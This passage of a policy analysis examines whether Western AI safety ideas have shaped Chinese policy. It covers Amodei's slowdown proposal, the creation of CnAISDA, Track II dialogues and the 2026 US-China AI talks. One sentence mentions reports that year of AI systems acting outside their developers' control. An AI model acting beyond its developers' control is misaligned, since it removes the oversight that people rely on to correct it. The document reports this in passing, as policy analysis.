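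Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives a reason to doubt that many foreign ideas reach Chinese debates and rules. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee argues that Americans mostly weigh safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh speed against the Party's control over information, data and social order. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six categories of AI risk. He began with hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology. China does have specialists in the dangers of the most advanced models, but they appear to have much less authority than the security and industrial agencies. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which also makes it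 harder to tell which danger a Chinese official has in mind.

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan told the journalist Derek Thompson that Americans fit every AI accident or breakthrough into a story about approaching artificial general intelligence, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If he is right, China's leaders have not yet adopted a Western view of the subject, despite years of Western writing on it.

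Official concern has nonetheless grown. According to Lee, the CAC's latest governance framework recognises the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biological threats. This change would be consistent with Western warnings having an influence, but Chinese officials also had domestic reasons to worry. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July 2026, described Chinese developers as nearing a model comparable to Mythos, an Anthropic system whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington. The same piece quoted Xi telling an AI conference that China must take the technology's risks seriously. Officials who expected such a model from a Chinese company within months would have had reason to worry even without American warnings.

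### The proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "require cooperation with China", as The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported. He also wrote that American companies had to keep their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one.

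Within days, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering" and the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Some Western commentators concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety.

Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Sophie Zhuang disagreed. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) describes the wider Chinese technology and policy community as sceptical. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in AI policy told the researchers privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in a slowdown as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the community as a whole is "in no way embracing"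 the idea.

They attribute the official hostility to what Amodei had attached to his proposal. When someone combines a technology policy with an attack on the Party, they write, the Party will "invariably focus on the attack, not the proposal". Events that summer partly support this explanation. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had all said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media gave their remarks some coverage, and officials issued no statement. The Associated Press, in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), likewise described the ministry as objecting to Amodei's call for Washington to curb Chinese AI.

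The state press also mostly did not dispute the risks themselves. Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), published in the *Global Times*, argued that declaring a winner in the AI race would not make shared AI risks disappear, and quoted an expert who called cooperation the only way forward. Two days later the paper published Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts dismissed the American debate over slowing down, saying that both camps wanted to contain China.

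But the summer comparison shows only that officials kept quiet when nobody attacked the Party, not that they would have welcomed a politer proposal. It is also hard to separate the attack from the proposal in Amodei's essay, because the export controls were part of his plan. State media criticized the plan as well as its tone, objecting that he wanted to hold Chinese companies back and then use the American lead to build a global safety regime. Politer wording would not be enough if China is, as Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International, "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Su said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability."

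The private interest in a slowdown that Sheehan and Zhuang report is the most promising evidence for anyone hoping to influence Beijing, and also the hardest to check. They don't name the people they spoke to, who may be more worried about AI, or more open to foreigners, than their colleagues. Sheehan has firmer support for some of his other reports from the same community. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he says that fear of unemployment has spread among Chinese policy specialists, and he can point to policy documents and state media as well as conversations. On AI development itself, the public documents so far point away from a slowdown.

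### Borrowing and influence

When Chinese actors borrow a foreign idea, they decide what to use it for and discard the parts they don't need. Outsiders have influence only if they want a particular change in China and help bring it about.

By this test the algorithm registry is at most a case of borrowing, because the mayor of New York was trying to make his own agencies more open and wasn't trying to shape Chinese internet regulation. The same is true of most of the American work in the deepfake articles. Carnegie's explainer comes a little closer to influence, since its makers were asking how countries in general should respond, but it informed a newspaper story and had no known effect on any rule. Some of the Chinese research that led to the delivery workers' clause also drew on American scholarship, though again no American was seeking that result.

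Tencent tried to change policy and probably succeeded with the name, but it is a Chinese company. Among the foreigners, Amodei made the clearest attempt. His essay drew a public rebuff, and nobody has shown that it caused the private interest in slowing down, which could equally have come from that year's reports of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. The four earlier essays reached a large Chinese audience but had no visible effect on any rule.

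The published record therefore supports the first half of Sheehan's claim much better than the words "even influence", but it may omit some successes. A Chinese adviser who takes an idea from an American contact has little reason to credit the American in public, and good reason not to when state newspapers describe American safety proposals as a plot to contain China.

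## What direct contact with Chinese officials and experts has achieved

Foreigners who meet Chinese officials and advisers in person may see influence that never appears in published documents. But Sheehan writes in his 2026 guide that the Chinese best placed to engage with Americans often hold no real power, and that those with power often have neither the experience nor the inclination to engage.

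The CAC has power because it writes the binding rules. It dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still thought they could enter the Chinese market, and it still hosts the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. He would want it at any talks about testing advanced models, perhaps in charge of a working group, but he thinks it is unlikely to lead a delegation.

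The Foreign Ministry has access to foreign officials but little part in writing the rules that Chinese developers must follow. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. A diplomat there can pass on an American concern about model testing, but another agency has to act on it.

Foreign hosts have some influence over which Chinese officials they meet. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and former AI researcher, to Britain's AI summit in 2023, and Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member who oversees industry, to the Paris summit in 2025. Zhang was far more senior, though Wu knew the science. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders thought the British had invited them at the last minute, whereas the French invited them early and at leader level. He thinks the Paris summit's different emphasis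 may also have affected the choice.

### How China came to have an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best evidence that outsiders got something they asked for. At the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study the safety of AI models, and some leading Chinese specialists began to want one for China too. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents to reconstruct what followed.

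In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes that November, and China didn't want to be left out. According to Sheehan, foreign specialists in AI policy told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing their government to create one. In July the Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". It didn't state which risks it had in mind, but some people took the goal as encouragement.

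The agencies argued about it through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan was told that they were competing for control of the new body. Would-be national institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, some with websites claiming the role. In a speech at the United Nations in September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide that presented a Chinese research network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. CnAISDA did not debut until February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, about three months too late for the meeting in America.

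The Chinese government had chosen an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), so it did not have to pick one of them. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget or dedicated staff, whereas Britain's institute had started with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 staff. CnAISDA's telephone number and address belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. It is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC).

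Foreigners set a condition in this case, and China partly met it. The evidence of foreign influence is stronger here than for New York's algorithm directory or the Western essays that Chinese readers have taken up. But the condition concerned membership of an international group, and China could meet it without changing how it treats its own AI companies. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. They saw few signs that the association would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, though some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had already done a lot of testing. A year later, Sheehan still found it unclear whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its member institutions.

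The people involved may have had a larger effect. CnAISDA gave a new platform to Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and to Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Two months after the launch, the Politburo held the study session at which Xi warned of unprecedented risks, and the official summary called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership's thinking. That is possible, but Xue and Yao had strong government connections before the association existed, so if they did persuade the leadership, they may not have needed the new institution.

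Chinese companies also adopted their own version of an international safety pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective action. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time, and two more signed in Paris. An industry alliance guided by MIIT later wrote a Chinese version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, compared with three Chinese companies for the international one. But signing a pledge is poor evidence of what a company does in its laboratories.

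Rules on extreme risks are more likely to come from the CAC's side of the system. In 2025 its standards committee, TC260, and a cybersecurity body published the risk framework that covers loss of human control. Sheehan reports that the framework now serves as the plan for batches of technical standards. A new TC260 working group on AI safety is leading work on many of them. Those standards are a better place than CnAISDA to look for proof that foreign safety ideas have changed Chinese policy.

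### What unofficial talks have produced

Scholars, former officials and other private experts from China and the West meet in Track II dialogues, unlike Track I talks, which are between governments. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 such Track II dialogues.

Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western experts. Their main visible product is a series of joint statements warning that advanced AI, whether out of control or in malicious hands, could threaten humanity's existence. The statements don't bind any government. Xue signed two of the first three. Yao has also given the warning in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024 he said of powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The statements therefore seem to reflect what some eminent scientists really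 believe, not just what they tell foreigners.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of its American participants, the former US officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Hass said some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others bring a sudden advance. Edelman said both sides worry about terrorists or other groups outside government using AI for biological weapons or hacking. He was also struck to hear people in Beijing admit that their government could not keep up with the technology.

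Hass told Edelman he had often heard people doubt that anyone outside government can do much to advance such discussions. Edelman replied that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. Private experts, he said, can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can then use the results or deny any connection with them. He suggested that a Track II dialogue may supply better ideas than official talks, but did not claim that it has better access. This is a reasonable defence, but success is very hard to demonstrate when governments can deny any connection, and neither man named a decision in Beijing that the meetings had changed.

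For a September 2026 article in ChinaTalk, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for government talks on AI safety from 1 to 5, first for the chance that the talks would make meaningful progress and then for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

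The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on whether it would work. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic and thought the topics more urgent. The topics that scored highest on both measures combined were the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from groups outside government, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

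Kimmel found his thirteen respondents through professional contacts and referrals, so the poll isn't representative of former officials or Track II participants. The difference between the two groups is still informative. The former officials had been through failed negotiations, which may have made them realistic about dialogue or just tired of it. The Track II participants know more about AI safety, but they have chosen to spend their time on dialogue, which gives them a reason to think it worthwhile.

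### The case against relying on dialogue

Some doubts concern the Chinese participants. Chinese academics do feed ideas into policy, but Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. A foreign participant can't easily tell a private conviction from a position that the Party finds useful. Fu Ying, the public champion of CnAISDA, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who leads the Tsinghua centre involved in talks with American think tanks. When she announced the association in the *South China Morning Post*, she also defended open-source AI, in which China is strong, against the warnings of the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Her closeness to the state is a reason for caution about her public statements, but it also makes her worth talking to, since a Chinese expert with no official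 connections would have trouble passing anything on to officials.

Helen Toner doubts that Beijing and Washington want the same thing from talks. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said her understanding was that the United States is usually more eager to talk, and that China knows this and uses it as leverage. Beijing breaks off discussions when it is angry and expects something in return for resuming them. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks. Toner added that AI talks can also appeal to China because they make it look like America's equal. She argued that talks China attends for that reason will do little to reduce risk. Asked who was to blame for the lack of negotiations, she saw "plenty of fault" on China's side.

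Past agreements have made American diplomats wary as well. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. According to Toner, the consensus is that China paused the theft, then resumed it within a few months. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a hotline set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks calls on a hotline for AI accidents could also go unanswered.

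Even an agreement that both sides kept might mean less than it seemed to. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the two governments agree on very little about what artificial general intelligence is, whether anyone could build it soon, or whether it would be good or bad. Language adds to the problem, because Chinese uses one term for both human-level AI and ordinary general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Kimmel points to a similar ambiguity in "secure and controllable" AI, which can mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

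In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner described five days at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, during a recent trip to China, her first in years. She drew her main lesson about dialogue from a Chatham House discussion, where the Chinese organisers could not agree whether to talk only about superintelligence or also about broader questions of development. A short visit and one meeting are slim evidence about a whole government, but they suggest that American negotiators shouldn't expect a single Chinese position, even among people who want to talk.

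Kimmel accepts many of these objections but not the conclusion that cooperation is hopeless. He would leave export controls to the economic talks, give up on agreement about censorship, and begin with a working group on one or two dangers that threaten both countries. Edelman answers that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue never depended on trust. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other but still sometimes discussed their most serious security interests. Neither addresses the possibility that Beijing prefers long discussions because they delay change, but both approaches would make that tactic less harmful to Washington, since exchanging information about a biological threat is useful even if no treaty follows.

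### The official talks

The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in 2024, and few people have praised it. Hass called it "shambolic" and said poor preparation had left the two sides expecting different agendas. Toner said it hadn't gone terribly but wasn't a good start. She said Washington sent some of its best AI policy specialists, while Beijing sent experts on America who knew almost nothing about AI.

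The list of participants only partly supports her account. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which Sheehan regards as a weakness. But his list also includes MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and a Party foreign affairs commission, so the agencies that make AI policy attended. The list doesn't show how much their representatives knew or whether the diplomats let them speak.

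After their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi announced a new dialogue. Sheehan judged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's most logical counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic relations with the United States and once ran the NDRC. The two men did meet in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of trade consultations. This channel has more political weight than the one used in 2024. It also puts AI in the same talks as tariffs and farm purchases, so either side could trade concessions on AI for something else.

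The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, standing next to him at the White House, said AI must always remain under human control. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that by 26 September the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and that the White House said their AI dialogue would meet by November. Jeffrey Prescott (2026) complained in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit had produced no apparent progress. He thought the hotline might amount to Scott Bessent and He Lifeng agreeing to answer their telephones, and cited a *WIRED* report that China had been noncommittal about anything more formal.

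On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the meeting. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

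As of early December, the official talks have produced a channel for incidents, a plan to compare testing methods, and a principle about military decisions, which the public knows through Bessent's description. Xi's government had already endorsed human control of AI in ethical norms that MOST published in 2021, so his words at the White House are not evidence that the Americans changed his mind. The plan to compare testing methods could matter more, because China already requires companies to test models before release. But the CAC's specialists would have to take part, and they have the least practice talking to foreign officials.

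Sheehan never expected a grand bargain. He believes that, at least for now, each country will take its most important steps on AI safety at home, and he doubts that either will act because the other has promised to do the same. He thinks the two countries can use talks to warn each other about new risks and share safety practices, such as ways of testing models. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
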